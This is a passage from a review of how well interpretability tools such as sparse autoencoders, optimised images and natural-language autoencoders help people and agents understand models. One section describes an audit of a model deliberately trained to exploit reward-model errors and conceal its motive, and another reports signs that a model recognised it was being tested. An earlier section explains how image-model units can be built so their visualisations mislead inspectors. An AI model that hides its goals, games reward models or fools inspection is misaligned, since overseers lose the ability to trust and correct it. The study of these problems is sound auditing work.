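The model could receive edited reconstructions as well as examples with high and low activations. The researchers make these reconstructions by raising or lowering the latent's activation inside the encoder and decoding the result into a picture. For example, the top images for one latent showed birds with pale tails, but the latent might have responded to the tail's position or to flight. Raising its activation turned the tail white, which suggested that it responded to colour.

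The last column averages all eight combinations of encoder and dataset:

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | Cars, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top examples and edited images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
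| All three kinds of images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Bottom examples helped far more than edited images. Adding bottom examples to the top examples raised the average by 5 points. Then adding edited images raised it by only 1 more, though they helped in seven of the eight combinations. The same model had written the descriptions from the top examples, so turning those examples into a sentence apparently lost useful information.

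### Visualisations that can be manipulated

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls an image model can make its optimised images show almost anything. Suppose a unit $F$ responds to feathers and a unit $D$ to doughnuts. They add a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimisation, and combine the three into a new unit:

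$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

where $k$ is very large. On a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During optimisation, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut.

Doing this to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer lowered the model's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, the researchers gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly the same optimised image, without any loss of accuracy.

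They also examined an unmodified network. If an optimised image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate similar units to photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of flowers or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose only in later layers.

Part of the problem is that you can infer little about a function's other values from its highest and lowest points. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, always guessing 5 is never off by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for a general neural network, no method of predicting the activation from its two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. They recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

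### What carries over to text

The argument about extremes applies to text too. Two latents could both reach their maximum activation of 9 on "harbour" and not fire on "stone", while only one fires at 6 on "river" and "lake". A search for the strongest prompt could return "harbour" for both. Examples from the whole range of activations would show the difference.

The manipulation might also work in a language model, though Geirhos and colleagues built it only for image models. It needs a classifier that separates optimised inputs from natural ones. Melamed and colleagues found that a simple classifier can do this when the optimised prompts are unreadable, but fluent prompts may be harder to detect.

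The percentages do not carry over to language models, because people can take in nine pictures at a glance but have to read nine passages. No controlled study seems to have tested whether people predict a language model's features better from corpus passages or from optimised prompts. The raters of ADAPT's prompts had already seen the corpus examples, so their ratings can't be used to compare the two.

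For text, the closest equivalent of the weakly activating images is probably near misses, because an SAE latent is off on nearly all text.

### People and text features

A few studies have had people make predictions about text features. The annotators in the *SAEExplainer* test always had a description, so their results can't be compared with predictions made without one. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) had three people each make 450 predictions about 30 latents, but used these only to check its judge model, which matched the people 97.3% of the time.

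*Semantic Regexes* reports that its structured descriptions help people build accurate mental models of features. The descriptions have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for a common way of writing ordinary descriptions.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested usefulness more directly. They trained a model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran its game transcripts through another model's SAE and looked for latents that became more or less active as training progressed. Each latent, or group of similar latents, suggested a hypothesis, such as that the player increasingly adopts Napoleon's persona. A language model that summarised the transcripts supplied other hypotheses.

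Three experts judged whether 54 of these hypotheses were clear and helpful. They rated the summariser's hypotheses highly, and rated groups of latents higher than single latents. The researchers then showed judge models one excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which came first, once with the hypothesis and once without it.

| Source of the hypothesis | Significantly improved the judges' answers |
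|---|---|
| Groups of latents | 26 of 29 |
| Single latents | 9 of 20 |
| Summaries of the transcripts | 3 of 14 |

The experts liked the summariser's hypotheses, but few of the hypotheses helped. The figures may make the latents look better than they are, because one of the two excerpts came from texts that matched the hypothesis.

A second study with people tested some of the best hypotheses and found that even latents that seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless", though some did help. Yan and colleagues believe this is the first study of whether SAE features help people with a practical task. It tests what latents reveal about a collection of texts, not whether a feature page helps someone predict the latent itself.

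### Discoveries and simpler alternatives

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes how researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a flaw in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One latent separated the two fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then checked how the texts ended. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space, so a classifier could do well on the dataset without learning anything about style.

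The flaw was real, but finding it did not require an SAE. An ordinary classifier trained on the same task was also most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

NLAs helped find a more consequential mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often before any plausible clue appeared in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

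### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

That case has no comparison without the tool, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive of exploiting supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, then trained it to act on 47 of them and conceal why.

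An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report went beyond listing the model's odd habits and established that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

| Access to training data | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 15% success with an NLA and under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools |
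| All of it | The NLA raised the success rate |
| Only the pretraining texts, which include the invented documents | Searching the texts worked well, and the NLA added nothing |

The figures in the first row come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). SAEs did not reliably help at any level of access. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connects them. In successful runs, the agent typically prompted the model to show one of the habits, then read NLA descriptions that linked it to known errors in reward models. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

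Agents did better with only the pretraining texts than with all the training data. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the data from later stages of training because they expected the cause to be there.

These results are evidence that NLAs can help an auditor, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs without training data. The test also favoured NLAs in some ways:

- The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for errors in reward models. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, although they often mentioned particular habits.
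- They extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it.
- The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it may have known about the invented documents already. An auditor may not care whether the answer came from the activation or from the NLA's own weights, but it matters for the claim that NLAs read activations. Giving the same NLA activations from an ordinary Claude model would help to separate the two.

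For 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. The figure for real conversations was under 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this against the model's actual beliefs, so they tested the prediction that rewriting test prompts to look more realistic would make such descriptions less common. On all 11 tests they rewrote, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They counted a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so the percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

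### Can agents find the right latent?

In September 2026, Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested agents on a common task in SAE research. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and has to find the best latent for it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It writes its own test texts, sees which latents fire on them, compares candidates and submits one. The benchmark has 20 such tasks and scores each submitted latent on new texts in three ways:

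- **Rank** compares how strongly the latent fires, relative to all others, with a latent chosen by experts. If $r$ is the submitted latent's average position on texts about the concept and $r_e$ is the expert latent's, the score is $100 \times 2r_e/(r + r_e)$. Positions of 45 and 5 give a score of 20.
- **Activation** measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from near misses and unrelated texts. The score is 100 for perfect separation and 0 for chance.
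- **Steering** measures how much more the model writes about the concept when the latent's direction is added, compared with normal output or a random direction, whichever is higher.

These are the results for five of the ten agents:

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert latents | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
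| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the experts at finding latents that fire on the right texts, but the latents they chose were much worse for steering. This may be due more to the tool than to the agents' judgement, because the tool showed only activations and didn't let them try steering. By contrast, some of the expert latents came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets, so people had already selected them for their effect on the output.

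Good test texts helped agents avoid mistakes. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a latent for cats, one candidate fired at 32.9 on sentences about cats. The agent then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and the latent fired at 44.0 and 24.5. The agent concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat" and chose the expert latent instead.

But agents also misread their own results. Claude Opus 5 submitted a latent for Portuguese that had fired at 3.8 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on its English translation. GLM-5.2 submitted a latent for clinical symptoms that fired at 70.3 on a medical history with no symptoms, and in its report it dismissed that activation as negligible.
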